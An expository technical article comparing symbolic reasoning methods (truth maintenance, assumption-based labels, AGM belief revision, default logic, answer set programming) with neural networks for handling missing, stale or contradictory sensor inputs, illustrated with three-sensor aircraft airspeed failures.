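# Symbolic reasoners and neural networks under missing or contradictory inputs in safety-critical systems

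## Missing and contradictory inputs, and two ways of handling them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a train's brakes, or an insulin pump. These systems rely on measurements, which sometimes go wrong. For example, a probe ices over, a message arrives late, or two instruments show different values for the same quantity. The system usually has to act anyway, and engineers have built both symbolic reasoners and neural networks, two quite different kinds of program, to decide how.

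A symbolic reasoner derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules that people wrote. One rule might be "if two airspeed sensors agree within 10 knots, take their average as the airspeed". An engineer can read that rule and trace any conclusion back to the facts behind it. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Here it is mostly a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs match a set of examples. The network's response to a failed sensor depends on those examples, because nobody writes a rule for it.

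*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) states a common view that symbolic AI is brittle when information is incomplete, while neural networks can generalise from partial and noisy data. Engineers use the term "graceful degradation" when performance declines gradually as inputs worsen, rather than collapsing suddenly. Calling a system "brittle" or "graceful" is an empirical claim that nobody can test without first specifying the kind of bad input and what counts as doing well.

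### Kinds of bad input

An input is incomplete if a value the system expects is absent, late or out of date. Inputs are inconsistent if they cannot all be true, or if they contradict the system's model of the world. Five kinds of problem behave differently enough to need separate treatment.

| Kind | Example with airspeed | What can reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | No number arrives | The empty slot |
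| Stale | 250 knots, measured 40 seconds ago | A timestamp, or a value that never flickers |
| Source against source | 250 on one sensor, 130 on another | Comparing the two |
| Source against model | 130 knots of airspeed, 240 knots over the ground, light wind | A rule linking airspeed to other quantities |
| Wrong but plausible | 235 on every sensor, true speed 250 | Nothing in the data |

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026), a research programme on robot perception, groups sensors that degrade and sensors that disagree under "incomplete reliability". That category is too broad for this comparison because a program can detect a missing value immediately, but it cannot tell from a disagreement between two sensors which one is wrong.

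Which of the table's last two rows a case falls in depends on what checks the system has. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, ATSB (2022), tracked a change that Airbus published for its A330-900 in April 2025. During the take-off roll, the aircraft now stops using any airspeed source that differs from ground speed by more than 30 knots. With this check, three equally wrong airspeeds that would otherwise look fine can contradict the model. The check still misses an error of 20 knots in still air, and the designers cannot reduce the threshold to zero because wind makes airspeed and ground speed differ even on a healthy aircraft.

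One physical fault can also make data missing at one moment and wrong at another. ATSB's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* describes an A330 that took off from Brisbane in 2018 with covers still on all three of its airspeed probes. The main displays first showed red flags in place of a speed, then a mixture of flags and unrealistically low speeds.

### Three airspeed sensors

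Airliners measure airspeed, the speed relative to the surrounding air, with pitot tubes: forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air and register its pressure. If the aircraft flies too slowly the wing stalls, and if it flies too fast the structure may suffer damage. Consider an aircraft with three such sensors and a true airspeed of 250 knots, in three cases:

- The missing reading: two sensors show 250 and the third is silent.
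- The lone dissenter: the sensors show 250, 250 and 130, and the third is faulty.
- The wrong majority: the sensors show 130, 130 and 250, and ice has blocked the first two.

The simplest rule-based way to handle contradictory inputs is a vote. In 2009, the A330's flight-control computers normally used the median of three airspeed readings. If one reading differed too much from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two then diverged, the computers rejected both.

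In the missing-reading case, a vote of this kind correctly gives 250, but the aircraft no longer has a third reading to settle a disagreement. If one of the two remaining readings then drops to 130, the computers can detect the conflict but not resolve it. In the lone-dissenter case, the median is 250 and the vote discards the faulty sensor's reading. In the wrong-majority case, the median is 130 and the vote discards the only correct reading.

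That last case looks rare, though engineers plainly take it seriously. In *Unreliable Speed*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine of December 2007, Barthe warned crews that two or even all three sources may give identical but erroneous data, for instance in icing or volcanic ash, and told them not to reject a suspect source by instinct. An Airbus crew procedure, *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, consulted here only as a copy on a pilots' forum, describes the mechanism. If two speeds drift away together, the aircraft treats the correct third source as the faulty one. The US Department of Transportation published a proposed rule on a related weakness in A330s and A340s. After a large disagreement had disconnected the autopilot, two sources could become similar while still wrong, and the computers would then allow the autopilot to engage again, possibly with an abrupt pitch command.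 FlightGlobal reported that Airbus found trouble from consistent but wrong airspeeds on the A320neo family in simulation, but that the European regulator said the condition had not occurred in operations.

Airbus' *Look out for Ice Ridges on the Lower Nose Fuselage* (2018) analyses a similar incident, in which an A320 took off with ice on the fuselage ahead of its probes. One airspeed source under-read by up to 40 knots and another by up to 35. The two did not match each other closely enough to outvote the third, and the automation rejected all three. The crew compared the displays with the ground speed, switched off the two low sources and flew back on the remaining one.

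No rule or network that uses only the three readings can reliably identify a wrong majority. The readings 130, 130 and 250 also occur when the aircraft is flying at 130 knots and the third sensor is stuck high. Such a rule or network must return the same output in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them unless it declines to answer. Siding with the majority assumes that one fault is more likely than two. If each sensor fails independently once in 1,000 flights, a particular pair fails together once in a million, and the odds favor the majority by 1,000 to 1. If a single icy cloud blocks that pair once in 10,000 flights, the odds drop to 10 to 1. (These rates are only for illustration.) Ice is a real shared cause. Ratvasky, at NASA, reports 71 pitot-probe anomalies on a research aircraft that flew into ice-crystal cloud, although that total does not by itself show how many probes failed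 at the same time.

Resolving this problem requires information beyond the three readings. One source is the recent history of the readings, which the A330's computers used when they reacted to a fall of more than 30 knots in the voted speed within one second. This check catches a sudden blockage but misses a slow one. Another source is a model of how the aircraft moves. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) starts from the observation that three-sensor monitoring can handle only a single fault. A companion work, *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016), sets a benchmark in which two of the three sensors always fail simultaneously. The benchmark also forbids relying on the other air-data sensors during the fault, since whatever disabled two probes has probably affected the rest.

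### What bad inputs do to a logic and to a network

Suppose a programmer enters the lone dissenter naively, as facts about the world. Sensor one supplies "the airspeed is 250 knots" and sensor three supplies "the airspeed is 130 knots". Since an aircraft has only one airspeed, the program now holds both a statement and its denial. In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, anything at all follows:

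1. The airspeed is 250 knots.
2. Therefore the airspeed is 250 knots or the landing gear is down. (An "or" statement is true as soon as one half of it is.)
3. The airspeed is not 250 knots.
4. Therefore the landing gear is down.

The same four lines also prove that the landing gear is up, because the proof doesn't depend on any fact about the gear. Logicians call this explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* says the conclusion "could be absolutely anything at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* traces the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

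In practice, a program seldom tries to prove anything about landing gear, and a small rule set may just act on whichever speed it retrieves first, though that is dangerous too. The danger grows with the amount of information stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large stores of information pick up contradictions from entry errors and from multiple sources, that no clean-up technique is guaranteed to remove them all, and that the hidden ones can generate spurious answers.

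Most remedies begin by storing what a sensor reports instead of treating the report as fact. The program stores "sensor three reads 130", which is true even if the sensor is faulty, and infers "the airspeed is 130" only by assuming that sensor three is healthy. If conclusions conflict, the program can then reject one of its assumptions, and the logic remains usable. A truth maintenance system keeps track of these assumptions by recording the reasons for each belief.

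A network has no counterpart to explosion, because it does not represent two inputs as contradicting each other. It produces an output for every list of numbers. A plain average of three inputs, a very crude stand-in for a network, does the same. It returns 210 knots for the lone dissenter and 170 for the wrong majority. It cannot run on the missing reading until someone puts a number in the empty slot, and with a zero there it returns 167. None of these outputs comes with an error message. A trained network weighs its inputs in a far more sophisticated way, but it too gives no error message for such inputs, and someone still has to decide what goes in the empty slot.

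Training can include faults. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022) describes a deep network for detecting faults in aircraft air-data sensors, with one no-fault case and five fault cases. It models the airspeed fault as a loss of 50 to 100 per cent of the reading. In the running example, a reading of 130 against a true 250 is a loss of 48 per cent, just below that range. The 40-knot error on the icy A320 is also below the range at any speed over 80 knots. The network might well flag such cases anyway, but this would have to be tested, since no rule in the network covers them.

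Even this limited evidence doesn't fit a simple contrast between brittle rules and graceful networks. According to Airbus, one affected probe on the A320, A330 or A340 causes no loss of any system, while two or three may disable the autopilot, automatic thrust and some flight protections. The rules therefore tolerate the first fault, but further faults can disable several functions at once. Among networks, Mohan reports that corrupted sensors can lower the results of leading camera-and-laser systems by 5 to 16 points on a standard scene-labelling score, and that adding a corrupted sensor can make results worse than using one good sensor alone. His own network, which estimates how reliable each sensor is, lost 1.2 points under sensor failure, while a baseline network lost about 5. Since both are networks facing the same kind of fault, the gap comes from their design.

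### Four measures

An example test has 1,000 clean sets of readings and the same 1,000 with faults added. Program B gets 950 of the clean sets right. On the faulty sets, it gives 792 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and declines to answer 200 times.

Performance retained is the score on degraded input divided by the score on clean input. A system that scores 950 on clean input and 792 on degraded input retains 83 per cent. Mohan and many others instead report the drop in points. The same five-point drop retains 90 per cent of a clean score of 50, but 94 per cent of a clean score of 80.

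The abstention rate is the share of cases in which the program declines to answer, here 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes selective classifiers as predicting only when confident. Work on these classifiers usually reports coverage, the share of cases answered, which here is 80 per cent.

The silent-failure rate is the share of all cases in which the program gives a wrong output with no sign that anything is wrong. Here it is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 per cent. Selective risk divides the same errors by the answered cases only, which gives 8 in 800, or 1 per cent. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the chance of a silent failure once the system has accepted a prediction. The silent-failure rate equals selective risk times coverage, the share of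 cases answered. It therefore falls if a program merely answers less often, so it should be reported with the abstention rate. Both figures depend on the program's confidence threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) moves this threshold from 0 to 1 and plots risk against coverage at each setting, and a designer then picks a point on the curve.

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases in which the program raises an alarm or abstains. If B does either in 20 of the 1,000 clean cases, its rate is 2 per cent.

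Program A has the same clean score and always answers. On the faulty sets it gets 900 right and 100 wrong.

| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance retained | 95% | 83% |
| Silent-failure rate | 10% | 0.8% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2% |

A degrades more gracefully by the measure in the first row, performance retained, but it also gives more than twelve times as many wrong answers that nobody has reason to doubt. Performance retained counts lucky guesses as correct and refusals as errors, so a program that never refuses has an advantage.

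Averages also hide how failures cluster. Suppose the 1,000 faulty sets are 600 missing readings, 390 lone dissenters and 10 wrong majorities. A median vote gets 990 right, so its silent-failure rate is only 1 per cent. But all ten failures are wrong majorities, and on a real aircraft they could all occur within the same minute.

Evaluating error detection alone can be misleading. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows a case in which the method that ranks best at detecting a classifier's mistakes is also the one that caused extra mistakes during training. The paper recommends evaluating accuracy and detection together.

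False alarms can do harm when there are many of them. If a real fault occurs in one set of readings in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent produces about 20 false alarms for each real fault. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* explains that wind and sensor faults disturb the same airspeed measurement, so a threshold wide enough to ignore the wind is less sensitive to faults. People who expect false alarms may also ignore true ones. The ATSB describes an A320 crew who, after a brief airspeed disagreement, followed a procedure that cautioned about false stall warnings. When a genuine stall warning sounded on the approach, they assumed it was false.

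### When declining to answer helps

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the information is insufficient. It prevents a wrong output, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what happens instead. A safe state is a condition the system can fall back to without causing harm, such as a train standing still on its track. Roughly, a program should abstain when the probability of a wrong answer times the harm it would cause exceeds the harm from abstaining. Suppose the computed airspeed has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and acting on a bad value would cause harm of 100 on some scale. The expected harm from answering is 5. If abstaining means stopping on the runway, with a harm of 1, the program should abstain. If it means handing the aircraft to a surprised crew in cloud at night, with a harm of 20, the program should answer.

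An aircraft passes from the first situation to the second within a minute. Airbus' *Unreliable airspeed at takeoff* urges pilots to detect a discrepancy as early as possible in the take-off roll, while they can still stop safely. The Brisbane crew did not respond to the red flags until they were going too fast to stop safely. According to the ATSB, the 2025 change to the A330-900 includes the same boundary. If several airspeeds are wrong, the flight controls revert to a simpler mode at once, but the crew alert sounds immediately only below 80 knots. Above that speed, the system delays the alert until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet.

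An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for better data. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list availability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. An engineer can trade one for the other on the ground, but losing the airspeed in flight is itself a hazard, so designers have to provide a fallback. Barthe describes two for crews who cannot find the faulty source. The first is a set of tables of pitch angle and engine thrust that keep the aircraft at a safe speed without an airspeed reading, and the second is an optional display that derives a safe speed band from the angle of the airflow over the aircraft. Airbus' *Airspeed information whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a newer system that automatically removes a single wrong source and, when every pitot tube is wrong, computes a backup airspeed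 from other sensors, including the engines.

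## Truth maintenance: withdrawing a conclusion when its support fails

A program that has inferred "the airspeed is 130 knots" from one sensor's report may have to withdraw that conclusion and everything it derived from it. This is hard if the deductions are scattered throughout the program's code. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, moved the bookkeeping into a separate module, the truth maintenance system. He gave a fuller account in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979).

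The design splits a reasoning program into two modules. The problem solver contains the knowledge about aircraft and does the inferring. It sends the truth maintenance system a record of each conclusion and the statements used to draw it. The truth maintenance system then works out which statements currently have support. De Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS* that an expression with internal structure for the problem solver is a single unanalysed symbol for the truth maintenance system. The truth maintenance system therefore cannot detect that 250 and 130 conflict. The problem solver has to record the conflict as another inference, whose conclusion is a special statement, "contradiction".

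### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's system keeps one node for each statement and records each inference as a justification for a node. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" if none is. The basic kind of justification has two lists of nodes, and it is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. "Believing" a statement means only that its node is marked as in.

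For sensor one in the lone-dissenter case, the nodes might look like this:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor one reads 250 | (empty) | (empty) |
| Sensor one is faulty | no justification yet | |
| Sensor one is healthy | (empty) | Sensor one is faulty |
| The airspeed is 250 | Sensor one reads 250; sensor one is healthy | (empty) |

Sensors two and three have similar nodes. Sensor two gives "the airspeed is 250" a second justification, and sensor three gives "the airspeed is 130" its only justification.

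A justification with two empty lists is always valid, and Doyle calls the node it supports a premise. A node that rests on a non-empty out-list is an assumption. The program takes sensor one to be healthy because it has found no reason to think otherwise. (Default logic, which comes later, gives this kind of rule a formal meaning.)

The labels "in" and "out" record whether the program has a reason to believe a statement, not whether the statement is true. If sensor three goes silent, "the airspeed is 130" loses its only justification and goes out, though the airspeed may still be 130. A statement and its denial can both be out, which means the program doesn't know which is true. This is the natural way to represent a missing value.

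The system then withdraws conclusions by following the links. Suppose a probe-heater monitor reports that sensor one is faulty. "Sensor one is healthy" goes out, so the first justification for 250 is no longer valid. The second still holds, so 250 stays in. If sensor two also fails, 250 goes out, along with any conclusion that depended on it, such as "the flaps may extend".

Conclusions can support each other in a circle. Suppose the problem solver is given a 10-knot headwind. From an airspeed of 250 knots it derives a ground speed of 240, and from a ground speed of 240 it derives an airspeed of 250. If both sensors that supplied the airspeed fail, each speed still has a justification that looks valid, because the other speed is still believed. A naive check would keep both speeds forever. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, meaning a chain of justifications that never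 comes back to the node it supports.

Out-lists can produce a worse kind of loop, in which a node's only justification requires that same node to be out. Neither label is then consistent, because the justification is valid only while the node is out, and a valid justification makes the node in. Doyle treats such loops as bugs, most often caused by programmers who confuse "out" with "false". De Kleer warns that loops with an odd number of dependencies on a node being out can make the algorithm run forever, and that detecting them takes a lot of computation. In a flight computer, an endless computation would be a failure even if all three sensors worked perfectly.

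### Tracing a contradiction back to its assumptions

In the lone-dissenter case, the problem solver records that 250 and 130 together give a contradiction. All three sensors are healthy by assumption, so the contradiction node comes in. Doyle's system responds with dependency-directed backtracking. In de Kleer's outline of the 1979 version, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The system follows the contradiction's current support backwards and collects the assumptions it finds. Only one justification at a time counts as a node's current support. If 250 currently rests on sensor one, the system collects "sensor one is healthy" and "sensor three is healthy".
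2. It records that these assumptions cannot all hold. This record is a nogood, and it remains in force after the contradiction has gone.
3. It picks one of the assumptions as the culprit, say sensor three.
4. It gives "sensor three is faulty" a new justification, with the nogood and the remaining assumption on the in-list. "Sensor three is healthy" goes out, 130 goes out with it, and the contradiction disappears.

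This gives the right answer only because step 3 happened to reject sensor three. If the system had rejected sensor one instead, sensor two would still have supported 250, so the contradiction would have remained and the system would have had to backtrack again, choosing between sensors two and three. If it then rejected sensor two, 250 would go out and the program would settle on 130, having dismissed both good sensors. If it then rejected sensor three, the reason for rejecting sensor one would lose its support, because it relied on sensor three being healthy, and "sensor one is healthy" would come back in without further work.

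So truth maintenance revises earlier choices fairly well, but it provides no basis for making the right one. Its advantage over earlier methods is efficiency. Chronological backtracking undoes the most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. In a toy problem of de Kleer's with three two-way choices, trying every combination takes 24 lengthy computations and chronological backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 are easy to avoid, most of them by recording what depends on what.

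David McAllester developed a simpler variant, described in *An Outlook on Truth Maintenance* (1980), that reasons in ordinary propositional logic and makes it easy to change the premises. His later survey, *Truth Maintenance* (1990), describes a form in which every statement is true, false or unknown, and the system fills in a value whenever a single rule forces it. If the rules are clauses (statements joined by "or"), the time needed grows only in proportion to their total size, but the system misses some valid conclusions. For example, the rules "if the aircraft is in cloud, switch on the probe heaters" and "if the aircraft is not in cloud, switch on the probe heaters" together imply that the heaters should be on. But if the cloud detector has failed, neither rule forces that conclusion by itself, so the system leaves it unknown.

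### Labels: keeping every side of a disagreement

De Kleer came to truth maintenance from programs that troubleshoot electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, and since the circuit is broken, its predictions eventually contradict each other. It then needs to compare several incompatible explanations. Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If A and B conflict, it works with one and drops the other, even though conclusions that depend on A alone or on B alone may both be useful. It may also accept and withdraw the same statement many times while resolving a contradiction. A controller that read the airspeed during this process might get a value that the system was about to withdraw.

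De Kleer's assumption-based system attaches to each statement the assumptions it ultimately depends on. It uses these terms:

- An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {A1, A3}.
- A node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions together with the recorded justifications. With E for the environment, J for the justifications and n for the node, de Kleer writes E, J ⊢ n.
- A nogood is an environment from which the contradiction follows. Adding assumptions to a nogood can't repair it, so every larger set that contains it is a nogood too.
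- A label is the list of environments that the system stores with a node.

A label must have four properties. It is consistent if it contains no nogood, and sound if the node follows from each environment listed. It is complete if every consistent environment in which the node holds includes at least one of those listed. It is minimal if no listed environment contains another. Given all four, a node holds in a consistent environment exactly when that environment includes one of those in the node's label. De Kleer stores each environment as a string of bits, so this subset test is very fast.

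When the problem solver supplies a new justification, the system updates the labels:

1. It takes one environment from the label of each statement used in the inference and merges them. It does this for every possible combination, and for the node's other justifications as well.
2. It deletes any result that contains a nogood, and any result that contains another result.
3. If the node's label has not changed, it stops there.
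4. If the node is the contradiction, it stores the new environments as nogoods and removes them, and every set containing them, from all other labels. Otherwise it repeats the procedure for each node derived from this one.

In de Kleer's example, one statement has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D} and another has {A, C}, {D, E}. The only nogood is {A, B, E}. A conclusion that needs both statements has four candidate environments: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The second is dropped because it contains the nogood, and the third because it contains the first, so the conclusion's label is {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}.

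### The lone dissenter in full

Let A1, A2 and A3 be the assumptions that sensors one, two and three are healthy. The readings are premises, which hold in the empty environment. The problem solver sends four justifications.

1. Sensor one's reading and A1 give "250". Merging the empty environment with {A1} gives {A1}, so the label of "250" is {A1}.
2. Sensor two's reading and A2 also give "250". The label becomes {A1}, {A2}. The system does not list {A1, A2}, because it contains both of the others.
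3. Sensor three's reading and A3 give "130", with the label {A3}.
4. "250" and "130" give the contradiction. Merging {A1} with {A3}, and {A2} with {A3}, yields the nogoods {A1, A3} and {A2, A3}.

The system now removes these nogoods from the other labels, and finds nothing to remove. "250" keeps {A1}, {A2}, and "130" keeps {A3}. Three assumptions allow eight environments:

| Sensors assumed healthy | Result |
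| --- | --- |
| None | No airspeed |
| One | 250 |
| Two | 250 |
| Three | 130 |
| One and two | 250 |
| One and three | Contradiction |
| Two and three | Contradiction |
| All | Contradiction |

The order in which the readings arrive does not affect these labels. This improves on Doyle's system, where the result could depend on which culprit the program tried first.

The contradiction is now isolated. If the position of the landing gear depends on its own sensor, with an assumption G, its label is {G}, and a dispute about airspeed doesn't affect it. The program also can't use both speeds at once. If a routine averages 250 and 130, the result of 190 is supported only by {A1, A3} and {A2, A3}. Both are nogoods, so the result's label is empty, a warning that a plain average of the three readings would not provide.

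Some conclusions hold despite the disagreement. "The airspeed is above 100 knots" follows from a reading of either 250 or 130, so its label is {A1}, {A2}, {A3}, meaning that it holds as long as any one of the sensors is healthy. A decision that needs only this conclusion can go ahead before anyone has found the faulty sensor, which I expect engineers would find quite useful.

If sensor one is later found to have failed, the problem solver declares {A1} a nogood. The label of "250" shrinks to {A2}, so the value still holds. If sensor two also fails, the label becomes empty and only 130 remains.

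### Which side to give up

None of this determines whether the airspeed is 250 or 130. Two consistent environments would become inconsistent if any other assumption were added: {A1, A2}, which gives 250, and {A3}, which gives 130. Choosing the larger one is a majority vote, a rule the designer has to add. In the wrong-majority case, with readings of 130, 130 and 250, the nogoods are the same and the two speeds swap labels, so the rule picks the wrong speed, 130.

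More data can increase the number of assumptions a program must give up to keep a particular sensor. Suppose satellite navigation gives a ground speed of 240 knots, on the assumption G2 that the receiver works, and the wind is light, on the assumption W. An airspeed of 130 knots contradicts these, which adds the nogood {A3, G2, W}. In the lone-dissenter case, keeping sensor three now means giving up both other sensors and either the receiver or the light wind. Dropping sensor three means giving up one assumption instead of three. Most people would drop sensor three, but someone still has to supply the preference for giving up fewer assumptions. A later section replaces the count with probabilities over faults.

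Belief-revision theory studies what a reasonable change of mind looks like in general. Its standard form is AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. The AGM postulates are conditions that any rational version of these operations should meet. For revision they include:

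- Success: the new statement is among the resulting beliefs.
- Consistency: the resulting beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- Vacuity: if the new statement conflicts with nothing, the program just adds it.

These give an engineer a standard to test a program against, which the early truth maintenance systems lacked. They also give another reason to record that a sensor reported a value, instead of recording the value as fact. If the input is "the airspeed is 130", success requires the program to accept it, so the latest reading always takes precedence, however unreliable the sensor.

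A program that stores only the report must still drop either A3 or both A1 and A2, and the postulates permit either choice. AGM makes the choice using epistemic entrenchment, an ordering that determines which beliefs the program should give up first. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory requires such a preference structure but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. For airspeed, the ordering would have to come from failure rates, maintenance records and knowledge of how ice affects probes. If it ranks any two agreeing sensors above a third, the program can satisfy every postulate and still use 130 as the airspeed when the true speed is 250.

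### Costs

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so 30 assumptions allow about a billion. De Kleer's system doesn't list them all. He considered it practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because most contradictions show up in small sets and each small nogood rules out the vast number of larger sets that contain it. He argues that it is hard to construct problems that force the system to consider every environment.

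McAllester, however, notes that a single label can hold exponentially many minimal environments, even with simple if-then rules that contain no loops. Redundant sensors, which protect the aircraft, can cause this growth. Suppose "the aircraft is ready to land" depends on ten quantities, and each quantity has three sensors, any one of which can supply it. The label then has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal environments. With 20 quantities, it has about 3.5 billion.

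DeCoste and Collins proposed a remedy in *CATMS* (1991). Their system can compress a whole label into a single assumption. In the landing example, one such assumption, meaning "some airspeed sensor is healthy," would replace three environments, and ten such assumptions would reduce the final label to a single environment. However, the system must then expand environments to include the assumptions they imply, which moves some of the work from building labels to answering questions.

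Another option is to use a more limited system. McAllester observes that people who diagnose faults often care only about single faults, in which case they don't need the full generality of de Kleer's system. Considering only single faults would be a poor choice for airspeed, because the wrong majority is a double fault. McAllester's own method, which fills in true, false and unknown, keeps the time per question linear but misses the conclusions described above.

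Exact AGM revision is also hard. Almeida and Casals classify it as co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes it roughly as hard as proving that a set of logical conditions has no solution. Every known method for that takes exponential time on some inputs. Approximations run faster but may break the postulates. For a control computer with a deadline every few milliseconds, the worst case matters more than the average, so a designer would probably have to limit the number of assumptions in advance. The deadline also matters for de Kleer's labels, which may be inconsistent or incomplete until an update finishes.

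A reading stored as a premise never expires, so a program that must cope with stale data needs a further assumption for each reading, namely that it is still current. The program can then contradict that assumption once the reading is too old. De Kleer recommends adding such an assumption to any justification that may need retracting, because deleting the justification directly can force the system to recompute every label. But three sensors that each report ten times a second would create 1,800 of these assumptions a minute, and the program would have to discard old ones constantly. De Kleer's implementation does recycle assumptions it no longer needs, typically about 30 per cent of them in his experience, though he was not working with streams of sensor data.

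### Failures that the records cannot reveal

Both designs look for errors only among the assumptions. Doyle's backtracker treats every other belief as correct. Suppose a programmer forgets A3 and lets sensor three's reading imply "130" directly. "130" then holds in the empty environment, meaning that it depends on no assumptions. The contradiction with 250 makes {A1} and {A2} nogoods, so de Kleer's system removes all support for 250. Because one assumption is missing, the system accepts the faulty sensor's reading, even though every step in the record is valid.

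A missing rule can prevent the system from detecting a contradiction. If nobody has written a rule that an aircraft has only one airspeed, the system can accept both 250 and 130 while assuming all three sensors are healthy, and it will never record a nogood.

Even a complete set of rules can't detect data that are wrong but consistent. If all three sensors read 235 when the true speed is 250, "235" gets the label {A1}, {A2}, {A3}, just as it would if the sensors were right. The program fails silently, and its list of reasons looks flawless. Doyle (1983) came to prefer the term "reason maintenance", which he called less deceptive than "truth maintenance".

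## Rules for concluding from absent facts and from contradictory ones

Doyle's system treats a sensor as healthy unless it has information to the contrary. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, gives formal rules for conclusions like this, which a program draws from incomplete information and may later have to take back.

### Default rules and extensions

As Antoniou explains in *A Tutorial on Default Logics* (1999), a default rule has the form

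φ : ψ₁, …, ψₙ / χ

If the program knows φ, and can assume each of ψ₁ to ψₙ without contradicting what it already believes, it concludes χ. The names for the three parts are prerequisite (φ), justifications (ψ₁ to ψₙ) and consequent (χ). In Doyle's system a "justification" was the record of an inference, whereas here it is something the program assumes. A default for the third airspeed sensor might be

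sensor three reads 130 : the airspeed is 130 / the airspeed is 130

With an ordinary if-then rule, the system would have to prove that nothing is wrong with the sensor. Antoniou gives the example of a German football match that goes ahead unless there is snow in the stadium. If the organisers first had to prove that it would not snow, they could never schedule a winter game.

An extension is a set of beliefs that the facts and defaults together support. A program can find one as follows:

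1. It starts with the facts and everything that follows from them.
2. It picks a default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justifications the set does not contradict. It adds the consequent and whatever follows. On a separate list it writes the denial of each justification, since these denials must not turn out to be true.
3. It repeats step 2 until no further default applies.
4. If nothing on the separate list has entered the set, the set is an extension. Otherwise this order of applying the defaults has failed.

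In the lone-dissenter case, the facts are the three readings (250, 250 and 130) and the rule that an aircraft has only one airspeed. Each sensor has a default like the one above. If the program begins with sensor one, it adds 250, which contradicts 130 and so blocks sensor three's default. If it begins with sensor three, it adds 130, which blocks the other two defaults. There are therefore two incompatible extensions, and default logic does not rank the one supported by two sensors above the other. A "credulous" program picks one extension and uses it, while a "sceptical" program accepts only what all extensions contain.

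A small change in wording can leave a set of defaults with no extension. Suppose the programmer changes the justification of all three defaults to "this sensor is healthy" and forgets to add that a healthy sensor's reading is correct. After the program has concluded 250, nothing contradicts the health of sensor three, so its default still applies and adds 130. The set is now contradictory, so every statement follows from it and step 4 fails. The same happens in any other order, so no extension exists. Antoniou reports two views of such cases. One is that the programmer wrote nonsense and the logic should give no answer. The other, which seems better for an aircraft, is that a logic should tolerate faults, particularly when its information comes from many sources. Reiter proved that an extension always exists if each default's only justification is its consequent, as in the airspeed default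 above. A variant by Łukaszewicz stops just before the step that would cause the failure.

A subtler problem comes from an example by Poole, in which one of a robot's two arms is broken, but nobody knows which. By default, an arm is usable unless it is broken. In Reiter's logic, it follows that both arms are usable, because the logic checks each assumption separately without checking whether they can all be true together. The same would happen with two airspeed probes and a monitor that reports "one heater has failed" without identifying the probe. Schaub's constrained default logic requires the assumptions to be consistent with each other, so it gives two extensions, each with one usable arm.

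### Silence from a dead sensor

The closed-world assumption treats a statement as false unless it is recorded as true. Default logic expresses this as a rule with no prerequisite, under which the program concludes that a statement is false if it can consistently assume so. This works well for complete lists. For example, if an airport lists every closed runway, any runway not on the list is open. The open-world reading instead treats a statement missing from the record as unknown.

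When a vehicle receives no obstacle reports, the road may be empty or a sensor may be dead, so the vehicle cannot treat its reports as a complete list of obstacles. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bus that may cross a railway if no train is approaching. If the bus crosses whenever it has no evidence of a train, it will also cross when the sensors are faulty and send nothing.

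Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, has separate symbols for the two situations. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, traces the distinction to work by Gelfond and Lifschitz in 1991. "not p" means that p is not known to be true, while "¬p" means that p is known to be false. A query about p gets the answer "yes" if the program derives p, "no" if it derives ¬p, and "unknown" if it derives neither. The dangerous rule is

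```
clear ← not obstacle
```

where the arrow means "if". A safer version requires evidence that the sensor works:

```
working   ← test_passed
¬obstacle ← working, not obstacle
clear     ← ¬obstacle
```

The program receives "test_passed" only if the sensor has detected a known target within, say, the last half second. The second rule applies the closed-world assumption to obstacles only while the sensor is demonstrably working.

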